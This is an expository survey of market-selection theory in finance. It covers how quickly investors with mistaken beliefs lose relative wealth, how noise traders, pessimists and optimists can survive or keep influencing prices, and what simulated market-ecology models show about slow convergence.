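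A belief error of 0.1 about one stock gives a growth gap of 0.005 a year and a halving time of about 139 years. The same error about each of 25 independent stocks gives a gap of 0.125 and a halving time of about 5.5 years, almost exactly the speed in the calibration by Fedyk and colleagues. With a risk aversion of 3, the gap would be a third as large, and matching the calibration would take 72 such stocks.

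Two of the three economists had already made the general argument in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden, 2007). They found that the time needed to wipe out irrational investors is in many cases inversely proportional to the number of stocks. A process that takes about 500 years in a market with one stock would take roughly one year with 500 stocks. The "state space" of the title is the set of all possible outcomes, which grows very quickly with the number of stocks. If each of 25 stocks can either rise or fall, there are about 34 million combinations.

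When Fedyk and Walden calibrated their model to US stock data, irrational investors were wiped out in about fifty years. By that rule, this would take months in a market with thousands of stocks and about fifty years in a market with ten. The result suggests that US stocks offer far fewer independent bets than their number implies, although the size of the assumed errors also affects the speed. If "wiped out" means a loss of about 95 per cent, the growth gap is 0.06 a year, half that of the 2013 calibration. Fedyk and Walden consider this speed consistent with studies of how far individual investors underperform.

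Both figures depend on the size of the investor's error. The gap rises with the square of the error, so if the investor in the 2013 calibration misjudged returns by 10 per cent instead of 20, the same loss would take about a century.

### Small mistakes and what they imply together

Fedyk and colleagues attribute the severe losses to "probabilistically unsophisticated" investors whose mistakes seem small beforehand. In decision theory, people are probabilistically sophisticated if their choices between gambles fit a single consistent set of probabilities. Here the phrase seems to describe investors who form an opinion about each stock without working out what those opinions imply together.

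An investor who makes 25 independent errors of 0.1 each believes that a portfolio built on them has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If the errors are unrelated to the true returns, the portfolio earns nothing on average above the safe rate. With 500 such errors, the investor believes the ratio is 2.2, about seven times the stock market's ratio if that is 0.3. An investor who calculated this ratio would have good reason to doubt the forecasts behind it.

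Checking the forecasts one at a time would not help much. For a single stock, an error of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only after 400 years of returns. For the portfolio of 25 bets, the combined error reaches that level after 16 years, but by then the investor has typically lost 86 per cent of their relative wealth. The earlier objection that investors would correct their most expensive errors is weaker here, because a large total loss can come from errors that are each almost impossible to detect.

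A more serious problem is that the fast result requires very large bets. If each stock has a volatility of 30 per cent, an investor with logarithmic utility and a belief error of 0.1 stakes an extra third of their wealth on or against each one. Twenty-five of these bets add up to more than eight times the investor's wealth. Models with complete markets allow this, but few brokers would. If the investor makes the same mistakes but scales the bets down to total no more than their own wealth, the loss of growth falls with the square of the bet size, to about 0.0018 a year. The halving time then rises from 5.5 years to about 385.

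The 25-year result therefore fits a heavily leveraged stock picker better than a household with an ordinary brokerage account. Households that lag the market by several percentage points a year probably lose much of that for other reasons, such as trading costs.

### When many stocks amount to one bet

Real stocks tend to rise and fall together, and the effect of this correlation on market selection depends on the pattern of the investor's mistakes. The table shows halving times for an investor with logarithmic utility and a belief error of 0.1 about every stock. In the cases with correlated returns, every pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.3.

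| Returns and errors | 1 stock | 25 stocks | 500 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent returns | 139 years | 5.5 years | 3 months |
| Correlated returns, too optimistic about every stock | 139 years | 45 years | 42 years |
| Correlated returns, errors that average out to zero | not possible | about 4 years | 2 months |

An investor who is too optimistic about every stock is mostly making one mistake about the market as a whole. Buying more stocks spreads the risks specific to each company but leaves the risk they share, so the halving time hardly changes beyond the first few dozen stocks.

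If the errors average out to zero, correlation makes selection faster. The investor buys the stocks they overrate and sells short the ones they underrate, borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The stocks' shared ups and downs then cancel, so the position looks safer and the investor bets more on it.

An investor who is bullish on stocks in general belongs in the middle row. Uppal and Bhamra model an investor who feels psychologically closer to some firms than to others, and is therefore optimistic about some stocks and pessimistic about others. Those errors are closer to the last row, and investors who acted on them without limits on borrowing or short selling would lose their wealth quickly.

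An index fund, which holds every stock in proportion to its market value, removes most of these opportunities for error. Its owner may have mistaken opinions about 500 companies but can act only on an opinion about the whole market, by holding more or less of the fund. If the market's volatility is 15 per cent and the owner overestimates its return by 3 percentage points, the halving time is 35 years, as it was for a single stock.

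Adding securities does not always add ways to be wrong. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* notes that once there are as many distinct assets as possible outcomes, any further assets are redundant. For example, a tenth fund that holds the same companies as the first nine gives a mistaken investor nothing new to misjudge.

Iachan, Nenov and Simsek distinguish access to the market portfolio from portfolio customization, which is access to risky assets beyond it. They find that returns have become more dispersed among stock market participants in the United States, which is consistent with people using the extra choice. Dispersed returns alone do not show that wealth is moving to better investors, because luck also disperses returns. They also find that participants save more than nonparticipants. As in the single-stock economies, higher saving can offset losses from bad bets.

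### Many bets a year

A trader can also make more bets in a year by betting repeatedly on new events. If the bets are independent, then

growth gap per year = bets per year × average loss of log wealth per bet

This is why the daily coin bet in the first section halved relative wealth in a little over half a year. With 10,000 such bets a year instead of one per trading day, relative wealth would halve in three or four trading days.

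The bets have to concern different events, since trading more often on one mistaken opinion about a stock does not speed up selection. Someone who forecasts a price ten seconds ahead thousands of times a day has thousands of separate chances to be wrong, and learns the result of each almost at once.

High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, come closest to this. Many are market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. *Multi-Asset Market Making* (Roşu, Shkilko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Virtu Financial, which quotes prices for 25,000 securities at 235 trading venues. Virtu told investors that a market maker's success depends on responding accurately to data on similar and correlated securities. Because of these correlations, Virtu has far fewer than 25,000 independent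 bets at any moment, but it can make new ones all day.

With so many bets, results quickly become informative. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that the median high-frequency firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.5 in August 2010. At that ratio, a firm's average profit would be two standard errors above zero after about 50 trading days. An investor in the stock market with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 would need about 44 years. One month is a short sample, but even with a much lower ratio, high-frequency firms would get evidence far sooner than the stock market investor.

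These firms cannot compound their wealth as fast as their Sharpe ratios imply, because profitable trades are limited and extra capital does not create more of them. Under the growth formula, a trader who could reinvest everything at a Sharpe ratio of 4.5 would multiply their wealth by about 25,000 in a year, which no firm does. Selection among these firms therefore depends mainly on which ones get the trades and which ones give up.

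*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from January 2010 to December 2014. Records from Sweden's financial regulator covered every venue and identified both traders in each transaction. A few firms earned a disproportionate share of the revenue, and the differences between firms persisted. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

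The winners in Sweden were faster than their rivals but not better at forecasting. Baron and colleagues measured how quickly a firm placed an aggressive order after another trader accepted its standing offer in the same stock, and used a time close to the firm's shortest. A firm's speed rank mattered more than its absolute reaction time. The five fastest firms, and especially the fastest, earned much more than the others because they won more trades, but they earned no more per krona traded.

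Baron and colleagues tested whether speed caused the higher revenues by studying two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms with computers on its premises. Some firms became faster relative to the rest, and their trading results improved. Firms elsewhere were also spending heavily to become faster. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, begins with a high-speed fibre-optic cable that the company Spread Networks completed between New York and Chicago in 2010.

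A trading firm that gets faster can still fall behind, because only relative speed matters. The fastest firms in the Swedish market cut their reaction times substantially over the five years and new competitors entered, yet revenues stayed as concentrated as before. A slow entrant could have judged every stock it traded accurately and still left the market because faster firms had already taken the profitable trades.

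## Biased traders who keep their influence or their wealth through prices

In most of the markets described so far, mistaken traders lose wealth to accurate ones who are equally patient, and their effect on prices fades as they lose it. (The influence of Easley and Yang's loss-averse investors fades even faster than their wealth.) But mistaken traders also change the prices everyone else faces, which can reward them for their mistakes or preserve their influence after they have lost nearly all their wealth.

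### Noise traders who profit from the risk they create

Noise traders trade on worthless information as if it were useful. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes an economy in which these traders earn higher average returns than rational investors, even though the only risk comes from the noise traders' own changes of mind.

In this model, people live for two periods. They invest when young and sell everything to the next generation when old. They can buy two assets, which pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can turn the first asset into consumption goods and back at a fixed rate, so its price is always 1. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what people will pay for it. It would also cost 1 if everyone were rational, but each generation of noise traders misjudges its future price by a random amount.

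A rational investor who buys the second asset at 0.90 has to sell it next period, when the new noise traders may be even more pessimistic, so the investor can't wait for the price to return to 1. Rational investors therefore limit their purchases, and the asset has to be cheap enough on average to compensate holders for the uncertain resale price.

If noise traders are bullish on average, they hold more of this asset than rational investors do and collect more of the compensation. Their average gain exceeds that of rational investors by

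o − (1 + r)²·(o² + v) / (A·n·v)

Here o is the average amount by which noise traders overestimate the asset's future price, v is the variance of their errors, n is their fraction of the population, r is the safe rate and A measures everyone's dislike of risk. The first term is the gain from holding more of the asset. The second term contains two costs. Bullish noise traders push up the price they pay, which accounts for o². They also buy most when other noise traders are buying, so they tend to buy high and sell low, which accounts for the v beside it. Friedman relied on this second cost when he argued that speculators who destabilize prices lose money. Both costs shrink when rational investors dislike risk more or face more of it, because those investors are then more reluctant to bet against the noise traders.

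Noise traders earn more than rational traders only if they are moderately bullish. If their average bullishness is zero or negative, they gain nothing from larger holdings, and if it is very large, they overpay by too much. Even moderately bullish noise traders earn more only if people dislike risk enough and the noise traders are numerous and erratic enough.

Noise traders produce nothing, so the extra returns must come from someone else. De Long and colleagues imagine an economy without noise traders where people suddenly learn that some will arrive in the next generation. The price of the second asset drops at once, and its current owners bear the loss. Later generations earn more because they buy at the lower price.

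De Long and colleagues point out that higher average returns do not guarantee survival. The noise traders' returns are also more variable, so their log wealth could still grow more slowly. The model cannot show whether this happens, or give a halving time, because its traders do not live long enough to accumulate wealth.

De Long and colleagues study what happens when new traders imitate existing ones. In one version of their model, a few newcomers in each generation switch to whichever strategy recently earned more. If dividends are also risky, the noise traders' expected share of the population never shrinks to zero. In another version, newcomers compare how satisfied each group was with its results, which takes risk into account, and the noise traders' share falls towards zero. They find the first version more plausible, since people who copy a successful investor rarely ask how much risk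 that investor took.

They also use the model to explain a puzzle about closed-end funds, which own a portfolio of stocks and issue a fixed number of their own shares. A fund's shares should cost as much as the stocks behind them, but they often sell for less. In 1973 Burton Malkiel recommended buying these funds, which were selling at discounts of 20 to 30 per cent, but warned that the discounts might widen. An investor who may have to sell soon bears this risk. The discount narrows when a fund announces that it will let investors redeem their shares for the value of the portfolio, because investors no longer depend on what other people will pay.

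Noise traders need little wealth to move prices if most other investors are passive. When noise traders sell, people who keep a constant fraction of their wealth in stocks buy few of the shares, and the few investors willing to buy the rest demand a much lower price. If everyone else held the market portfolio at any price, a single investor who wanted more of one stock would push its price up without limit.

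### Traders who underestimate risk

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) do let wealth accumulate in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. Their noise traders misjudge how variable returns are and have no effect on prices. These traders can come to dominate the market, meaning that they eventually hold a high share of wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more.

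The growth formula from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose a stock returns 6 per cent a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent. A rational trader with a risk aversion of 3 keeps half their wealth in it, although holding one and a half times their wealth in it would maximise growth. A trader with the same risk aversion who thinks the volatility is 14 per cent puts all their wealth into the stock. This second trader's wealth grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster, so the rational trader's wealth halves relative to theirs about every 46 years. Any trader with this risk aversion who believes the volatility is between 9 and 20 per cent outgrows the rational trader.

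The rational trader has no reason to regret this, having chosen a safer portfolio over faster growth. However, the calculation assumes that the stock keeps returning 6 per cent more than the safe asset, no matter how much the noise traders buy. The argument that a nearly extinct group can recover requires only the weaker assumption that a group with hardly any wealth has hardly any effect on prices, but even that can be wrong.

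### How a trader with almost no wealth can halve the price of a stock

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2002) begins with an economy that lasts for one period. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1. The chance of a dividend below x is x², so low dividends are unlikely. Traders can buy claims that pay only if the dividend takes a particular value. If a single trader with logarithmic utility owns everything, the stock costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain.

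Now a trader enters who wants 99.9 per cent of everything if the dividend is below 0.001, and a fixed payment of about 0.001 otherwise. These claims cost about 0.3 per cent of all wealth, but the price of the stock falls from a half to a quarter of the price of the bond.

The chance of a dividend below 0.001 is one in a million. If it happened, the original trader would keep only a thousandth of the dividend, and with logarithmic utility would value a little extra consumption a thousand times as highly as before the newcomer arrived. The price of a claim to 1 dollar in these worst outcomes therefore rose from a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents. Half the value of the safe bond now comes from outcomes in which the stock pays almost nothing, so the stock is worth half as much relative to the bond as it was before.

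Kogan and colleagues chose the newcomer's purchases to produce this result. In their main model, a pessimist makes similar purchases because of mistaken beliefs.

### A pessimist whose influence lasts for 200 years

In Kogan and colleagues' model, the stock makes a single payment after 400 years, and nobody consumes anything until then. A rational trader and a pessimist, both with logarithmic utility, start with half the wealth each. The economy's expected growth rate is 5 per cent a year, with a volatility of 15 per cent. The pessimist's error about growth equals a parameter, set to −2, multiplied by the squared volatility. The pessimist therefore underestimates growth by 4.5 percentage points and expects only 0.5 per cent a year.

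The belief error is 0.3, so the growth gap is 0.045 a year and the pessimist's relative wealth typically halves every 15 years. After 150 years, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. The table shows a typical history, calculated from the model's formulas. Without the pessimist, the stock's Sharpe ratio would be 0.15 throughout.

| Years | Pessimist's wealth share | Stock price, as a percentage of its level without the pessimist | Sharpe ratio |
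|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.15 |

The result holds in most possible histories. After 150 years, the rational trader is the richer of the two in about 97 per cent of them, but the Sharpe ratio is still above 0.30 in about 89 per cent.

With logarithmic utility, the price of a safe bond, measured in shares of the stock, is the average of what it would be if everyone were rational and what it would be if everyone were pessimistic, weighted by the two traders' wealth. After 150 years, 250 years remain, and a disagreement of 4.5 percentage points about yearly growth compounds over them to a factor of about 77,000. A bond would therefore be worth about 77,000 times as many shares if everyone were pessimistic. Even with a weight of 0.12 per cent, the pessimistic price contributes about 90 times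 as much to the average as the rational price does.

The pessimist holds an ordinary portfolio of about one third stock and two thirds bonds, with no borrowing. But keeping this mixture for centuries, while the other trader holds only stock, has the same effect as buying claims on the worst outcomes, because the pessimist ends up with most of the wealth if the economy does terribly.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) give a more extreme example in another version of *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*. The economy grows by 12 per cent a year with a volatility of 18 per cent, but the pessimist expects it to shrink by 1 per cent a year. The pessimist's relative wealth halves in under three years, and after a century it is typically about six parts in a trillion. Yet the stock's volatility is still about 90 per cent over a wide range of outcomes.

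Cvitanić and Malamud (2010), in *Price Impact and Portfolio Impact*, argue that Friedman's intuition is correct if survival is judged by market values instead of probabilities. A trader who will almost certainly end up with nothing continues to affect prices exactly when a claim on their eventual share of all wealth has a substantial price today. After 150 years in the example above, about 99 per cent of a safe bond's value comes from outcomes in which the pessimist would own nearly everything. The pessimist's own wealth is tiny because total wealth would be very small in those outcomes.

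In Kogan and colleagues' model of two traders with the same risk aversion, only pessimists influence prices after losing their wealth. Cvitanić and Malamud show that optimists can too if risk aversion differs. With more than two kinds of traders, a group can lose its wealth and its influence on prices but still affect the portfolios that other traders choose.

### Why the influence depends on a distant horizon

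The pessimist's influence lasts so long because the final payment is 400 years away. In a typical history, the Sharpe ratio is halfway back to normal at the midpoint of the horizon, whatever its length. If the stock paid out after 40 years, the midpoint would be year 20, when the pessimist would still have 29 per cent of the wealth, a share large enough that an effect on prices would be unsurprising.

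If people also consume along the way, the averaging rule applies separately to payments at each date. Suppose the same pessimist holds 0.12 per cent of all wealth. A claim on the economy's output 30 years from now would be only 0.3 per cent cheaper relative to a bond that matures on the same day. The difference would be 9 per cent for output 100 years from now and 99 per cent for output 250 years from now. Someone who trades ordinary bonds would hardly notice a pessimist with so little wealth.

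In *Market Selection*, Kogan and colleagues prove a general version of the result for people who consume over time. If risk aversion has an upper limit, traders who vanish also lose their influence on how the market values payments a fixed time ahead, but some assets with very distant payments may remain mispriced. Cvitanić and Malamud likewise find that vanished traders can affect the returns on long-term bonds even when everyone's risk aversion is constant.

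If risk aversion can rise without limit, a vanishing group's influence on prices can last even over short horizons. That influence then depends on how much the group's share of consumption fluctuates, because the other traders consume whatever is left. If the share swings between zero and 0.1 per cent, everyone else's consumption changes by 0.1 per cent. At a risk aversion of 3, their marginal utility changes by only 0.3 per cent, but at 300 it changes by about a third, and prices move with it.

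This seems unlikely to matter in practice. People with a risk aversion of 300 would refuse almost any gamble, and Kogan and colleagues had to design the path of the economy's output to get an example in which a group vanishes but keeps its influence.

### Optimists who outlast rational traders

Pessimists never survive in the model where everyone waits until the end to consume, but some optimists do. Write e for the amount by which the optimist overestimates growth, s for the volatility of the economy and g for both traders' risk aversion. As the horizon gets longer, the logarithm of the optimist's final wealth relative to the rational trader's typically changes by

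[(g − 1)·e − ½·(e/s)²] / g

for each additional year. The second term is the usual penalty, half the square of the belief error. The first is a reward for optimism, which disappears when risk aversion is 1. Since the reward is proportional to the error and the penalty to its square, small errors help and large ones hurt. The optimist survives, and the rational trader vanishes, if e is less than 2(g − 1)s². In the terms Kogan and colleagues use, the optimist's parameter has to lie between 0 and 2(g − 1).

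With a risk aversion of 5 and a volatility of 18 per cent, the limit is a parameter of 8, or an overestimate of about 26 percentage points a year. The relative wealth of an optimist who overestimates by 1 point typically doubles for every 90 years added to the horizon. The doubling time is about 21 years for an error of 5 points and is shortest, at about 13 years, for an error of 13 points.

Optimists do well because the rational traders are so cautious. When rational traders with a risk aversion of 5 dominate the economy, the stock has a Sharpe ratio of 0.9. The growth-optimal portfolio holds stock worth five times its owner's wealth, but the rational traders hold stock worth only as much as their wealth. An optimist who borrows to buy more stock is closer to the growth-optimal portfolio.

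The optimist's purchases also make claims on good outcomes expensive and claims on bad outcomes cheap. The rational trader therefore gives up wealth in good outcomes, including some very likely ones, for more wealth in bad ones. This makes sense for someone who cares a lot about avoiding poverty, but it usually leaves them with less wealth. An extreme optimist mistakenly gives up wealth in likely outcomes to bet on very good ones that almost never happen.

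The 1991 paper's method holds prices at the level that rational traders would set. With the same risk aversion and volatility, it gives a very different limit, implying that an optimist could be wrong by up to 130 points a year and still survive. The method fails because it gets the optimist's portfolio wrong. If prices always behaved as they would in a market of rational traders, an optimist who overestimates growth by 52 points would put 4.2 times their wealth into the stock. But this optimist expects the economy to boom and optimists to become rich again, which would make the stock expensive and its future returns poor. To prepare for those poor returns, the optimist wants more wealth in a boom and so holds 17 times their wealth in stock, which makes recovery from losses almost impossible.

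The 26-point limit also depends on a volatility of 18 per cent, which is typical of a stock market. An economy's output is much steadier. With a volatility of 3.3 per cent and a risk aversion of 3, an optimist can survive an error of at most 0.44 points. The investors in the earlier example who overestimated growth by half a point would therefore still vanish, but their relative wealth would take about 1,400 years to halve instead of 180.

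Whether traders wait until the end to consume matters even more. If they can spend as they go, an optimist who expects to be rich spends more today. With standard utility functions, this overspending exactly cancels the reward for optimism and leaves only the penalty, so optimists vanish at the rate given for Yan's economy.

### When mistaken traders save their way out of extinction

The cancellation is exact because standard utility functions use the same number for dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) uses separate numbers for the two. Its traders all have the same risk aversion and the same elasticity of intertemporal substitution (willingness to shift consumption between years), and differ only in their beliefs.

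Consider a group of optimists with very little wealth in an economy that accurate traders dominate. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's model, gives formulas for the difference in wealth growth between the two groups. If b is the optimists' belief error, s the volatility of output, g the risk aversion and k the elasticity, the optimists' log wealth grows faster by

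b·s − [b·s/g + b²/(2g²)] + (k − 1)·[b·s + b²/(2g)]

The first term is the extra return that the optimists earn by holding more stock. The second is the cost of the extra volatility. The third is the effect on saving. The optimists think they have found excellent investments, and if the elasticity is above 1, they save more to take advantage of them. If it is below 1, they feel richer and spend more.

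Suppose volatility is 2 per cent, risk aversion is 5 and the optimists overestimate growth by half a percentage point, a belief error of 0.25. Under standard preferences, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution would be one fifth, and the optimists' relative wealth would halve every 111 years. If the elasticity were 1.5 instead, their relative wealth would double about every 83 years while the group remained tiny. About two thirds of their advantage in that case would come from saving.

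The optimists never take over completely, because a tiny group of accurate traders in an economy of optimists also grows. Its relative wealth doubles about every 88 years, mostly because the optimists have made the stock so expensive that selling it short is profitable. Either group recovers when it is close to extinction, so both survive.

Both groups can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. An elasticity above 1 makes this easier but isn't essential. In the example above, optimists who are wrong by half a point avoid extinction if risk aversion is above about 1.5 at an elasticity of 1.5, about 3 at an elasticity of 1, and almost 10 at an elasticity of 0.5. Pessimists have a harder time because they miss out on the return from stocks. If they are wrong by half a point and risk aversion is no higher than 6, they need an elasticity of about 2.

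With a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity above 1.2, even traders with enormous errors can coexist with accurate ones. Borovička explains that traders who think prices are badly wrong expect very high returns from betting against them, so they save a great deal.

A group in this economy can also survive while having little influence on prices, which is the opposite of the pessimist's 400-year example. When a group is close to extinction, it has almost no effect on the current prices of stocks or of bonds with any fixed maturity, even if it is certain to recover later.

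With only a century or two of data, an observer would struggle to tell whether mistaken traders were surviving or vanishing slowly. Under standard preferences a mistaken trader eventually vanishes, but luck can keep that trader ahead for a long time. QuantEcon calculates that if the belief error is 0.1 and the two traders start level, the mistaken one is still ahead in about 24 per cent of histories after 200 years, 13 per cent after 500 years, and about 1 per cent after 2,000 years.

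### Overconfident traders who make their rivals back off

The traders in all these models are too small to move prices on their own. Kyle and Wang showed in 1997 that a large trader can gain from overconfidence in a different way, because it can work like a commitment to trade aggressively, which forces a rational rival to trade less.

Suppose two funds learn that a stock is worth 9 dollars more than its price, and every thousand shares either fund buys raises the price by 1 dollar. If both are rational, each buys 3,000 shares. The price rises by 6 dollars, and each fund makes 9,000 dollars. Now suppose one fund trusts its information too much and thinks the stock is worth 11.25 dollars more. It buys 4,500 shares. The rational fund knows its rival will buy that many, so it buys only 2,250 to avoid pushing the price higher. The overconfident fund makes 10,125 dollars and the rational one makes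 5,063.

If both funds are overconfident, each buys 3,750 shares and makes only $5,625, less than if both were rational. But a fund whose rival is overconfident earns more by being overconfident too. Kyle and Wang found that two funds choosing managers can face this prisoner's dilemma and both hire overconfident ones.

The advantage depends on the rival noticing the overconfidence and responding to it. In a competitive market with many small traders, nobody trades less because one of the others is overconfident, but Hirshleifer and Luo showed in 2001 that overconfidence can be profitable there too. Noise traders push prices away from their proper values, and rational traders who dislike risk exploit only part of the mispricing. Overconfident traders think their information is more reliable than it is, so they trade more and make more on average. When strategies spread according to their recent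 profits, overconfident traders always remain a substantial fraction of the population.

Neither model gives a halving time. Kyle and Wang compare profits from a single round of trading, and Hirshleifer and Luo assume that more profitable strategies spread, rather than modeling how wealth compounds. The overconfident traders in both models could therefore have higher average profits but slower growth in log wealth, like the 1990 noise traders. They also profit at the expense of noise traders, so their advantage lasts only as long as noise traders keep trading at a loss.

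## Three strategies in a simulated market over 200 years

Formulas for who gains and who loses wealth, like those in the previous section, are hard to find once several strategies trade every day and each one moves the price, so some researchers simulate the market instead. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) simulated three common trading strategies for 200 years at a time. They compare a strategy to a species and the wealth invested in it to the size of its population, an approach called market ecology. On average, wealth drifts towards a mix in which all three strategies earn the same return. But the drift is so slow, and luck moves wealth so much, that individual markets keep moving away from that mix.

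### How the simulated market works

The market has a bond that pays 1 per cent a year and a fixed number of shares in one stock. The stock's fundamental value is the sum of its expected future dividends, discounted at 2 per cent a year. Scholl and colleagues give the growth rate of dividends as 2 per cent in their main text and 1 per cent in their list of parameters. The lower figure must be right, because the stock would be infinitely valuable if dividends grew at the discount rate. At 1 per cent growth, the stock is worth 100 times next year's dividend and returns about 2 per cent a year, half from dividends and half from growth.

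Value investors estimate the stock's value from past dividends. They hold more of the stock when its price is below their estimate, and they can borrow heavily to do so. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Their strategy can be profitable because changes in dividends are slightly correlated over time, which the value investors ignore.

Noise traders start from the same estimate as value investors but multiply it by a random factor that varies around 1. Deviations from 1 typically take six years to shrink by half, a half-life that Scholl and colleagues took from an estimate for real markets. They set the volatility of the noise at 12 per cent a year so that prices are more volatile than dividends by about as much as in real markets.

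Each day, the program looks for the price at which the three strategies together want to hold exactly the shares that exist. It then updates the wealth of each strategy:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + f × return)

The reinvestment rate, f, is 1 by default, which means each strategy keeps its own gains and losses. When f is above 1, outside investors also add money after gains and withdraw it after losses. Nobody learns or changes strategy.

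### Where the wealth goes

In the earlier examples with one stock, a trader with a fixed belief error and logarithmic utility falls behind at a fixed rate. In this market, a strategy's return depends on how much money follows it. Near the mix where the three strategies earn equal returns, adding 10 percentage points to a strategy's share of wealth would lower its annual return by about 1.9 percentage points for trend followers, about 1.1 for value investors, and less than 0.1 for noise traders. A strategy that loses wealth therefore tends to earn more on what remains, which usually keeps it from vanishing.

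All three strategies earn the same return, 2.05 per cent a year, when noise traders hold 43 per cent of the wealth, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. Someone who simply holds the stock earns 2 per cent. The noise traders' returns have a volatility of about 4 per cent, so an observer would need more than 26,000 years of data to distinguish an average of 2.05 per cent from 2 per cent with reasonable confidence.

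Individual runs of the simulation look very different from the average path. Scholl and colleagues started many runs with wealth divided randomly among the three strategies. After 200 years, the runs were often more than 20 per cent away from the point where all three strategies earn equal returns. Some large shifts in relative wealth took longer than a century.

They also measured how quickly the starting mix stops mattering, by comparing the spread of outcomes across runs with its long-run pattern. The Kullback–Leibler distance between the two fell by about four fifths in 200 years, equivalent to halving every 86 years at a steady rate. After that, random fluctuations dominated, and more time did not bring the runs closer together.

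These shifts in wealth affect prices. In one 200-year simulation, the strategies' wealth accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the stock's volatility and 33 per cent of the variation in mispricing. The most volatile periods came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich.

Scholl and colleagues changed the model's parameters one at a time to find out why convergence is so slow. Making dividends more or less volatile had no significant effect. Making the noise traders more erratic slowed convergence, because it made the results of all three strategies depend more on luck.

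### How long it takes to detect a better strategy

A short calculation shows how much luck can hide. Suppose a strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher than a benchmark's by d, and measure returns in units of yearly volatility. After t years, the strategy's average lead is d·t. The standard deviation of luck is √t, because good and bad years partly cancel. The lead is therefore d·√t standard deviations, and it reaches s standard deviations after

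t = (s/d)² years

Scholl and colleagues give the example of an index of large US stocks with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5. Many investors would be very pleased with a strategy that had a ratio of 0.6, which is 20 per cent better. Confirming that advantage of 0.1 at two standard deviations takes (2/0.1)², or 400, years.

The formula assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed, that the market stays the same, and that the benchmark's ratio is already known. An investor who had to estimate both ratios from uncorrelated records would need 800 years instead of 400. If the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.9, most of the luck would affect both, and 80 years would be enough. This is why a high-fee index fund, which can be compared with a cheaper fund that holds the same stocks, is much easier to identify than a bad stock picker.

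### Luck against drift in relative wealth

Market selection does not depend on anyone detecting the better strategy, but luck affects it too. Consider again a trader with logarithmic utility and a belief error of e, who competes with an accurate trader. The logarithm of the mistaken trader's relative wealth falls by ½·e²·t on average over t years, and luck has a standard deviation of e·√t. The drift overtakes one standard deviation of luck when

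½·e²·t = e·√t, so t = 4/e²

For a belief error of 0.1, this takes 400 years. By then the mistaken trader's relative wealth has typically fallen to 14 per cent of its starting level, but in 16 per cent of histories it is higher than at the start. The detection formula gives the same time if the advantage is set to half the belief error and the threshold to one standard deviation instead of two.

| Belief error | Halving time of relative wealth | Drift equals one standard deviation of luck | Drift equals two standard deviations of luck |
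|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 555 years | 1,600 years | 6,400 years |
| 0.1 | 139 years | 400 years | 1,600 years |
| 0.2 | 35 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 16 years | 64 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 16 years |

A bigger mistake speeds up the drift, but the outcome after a given number of halving times is just as uncertain. After one halving time, a mistaken trader is still ahead of where they started in 28 per cent of histories, whatever the size of the mistake.

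### Investors who move money towards winners

Investors might speed up selection by moving their money to funds that have done well. Scholl and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison, in which an established fund that earned 25 per cent in a year attracted new money worth 50 per cent of its assets. The fund therefore grew by 75 per cent, three times its return, which corresponds to a reinvestment rate of 3. Most flows are much smaller.

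In the simulation, raising the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3 made the market converge only slightly faster and made wealth fluctuate more. At a rate of 5, the market did not converge, because one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. At that rate, a fund that loses 20 per cent in a day loses everything, because withdrawals multiply the loss by five.

Chasing returns helps so little because it magnifies skill and luck equally. If flows triple the effect of every return on a fund's wealth, they triple both the drift towards better strategies and the random movements, so the drift takes about as long as before to outweigh luck. Investors could do better by judging funds on something more informative than past returns, such as fees, but the simulated investors look only at returns.

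Vie, Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evology*, tried to measure how real investors respond to past returns. For 3,562 US stock funds from 1994 to 2015, they compared each fund's monthly flows with its returns over periods from one month to ten years. The returns explained almost none of the variation in flows. This is weak evidence that investors ignore performance, because extreme values in the data could hide a real effect. In yearly totals for the fund industry, returns over the previous ten years had a positive but only marginally significant effect on flows.

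Even a ten-year record is weak evidence of skill when differences in skill are small. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio 0.1 higher than its benchmark's would still underperform the benchmark in 38 per cent of decades.

### How quickly a good new strategy attracts capital

The times are much shorter for an unusually good strategy. *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 2000) estimates that markets take years to decades to become efficient, the state in which no one can make unusual profits from the available information. The estimate starts from a strategy with a ratio of return to risk of 1, which traders consider good. By the detection formula, it takes four years to distinguish such a strategy from random trading, which fits the rule of thumb that a fund needs a five-year record to attract large investments.

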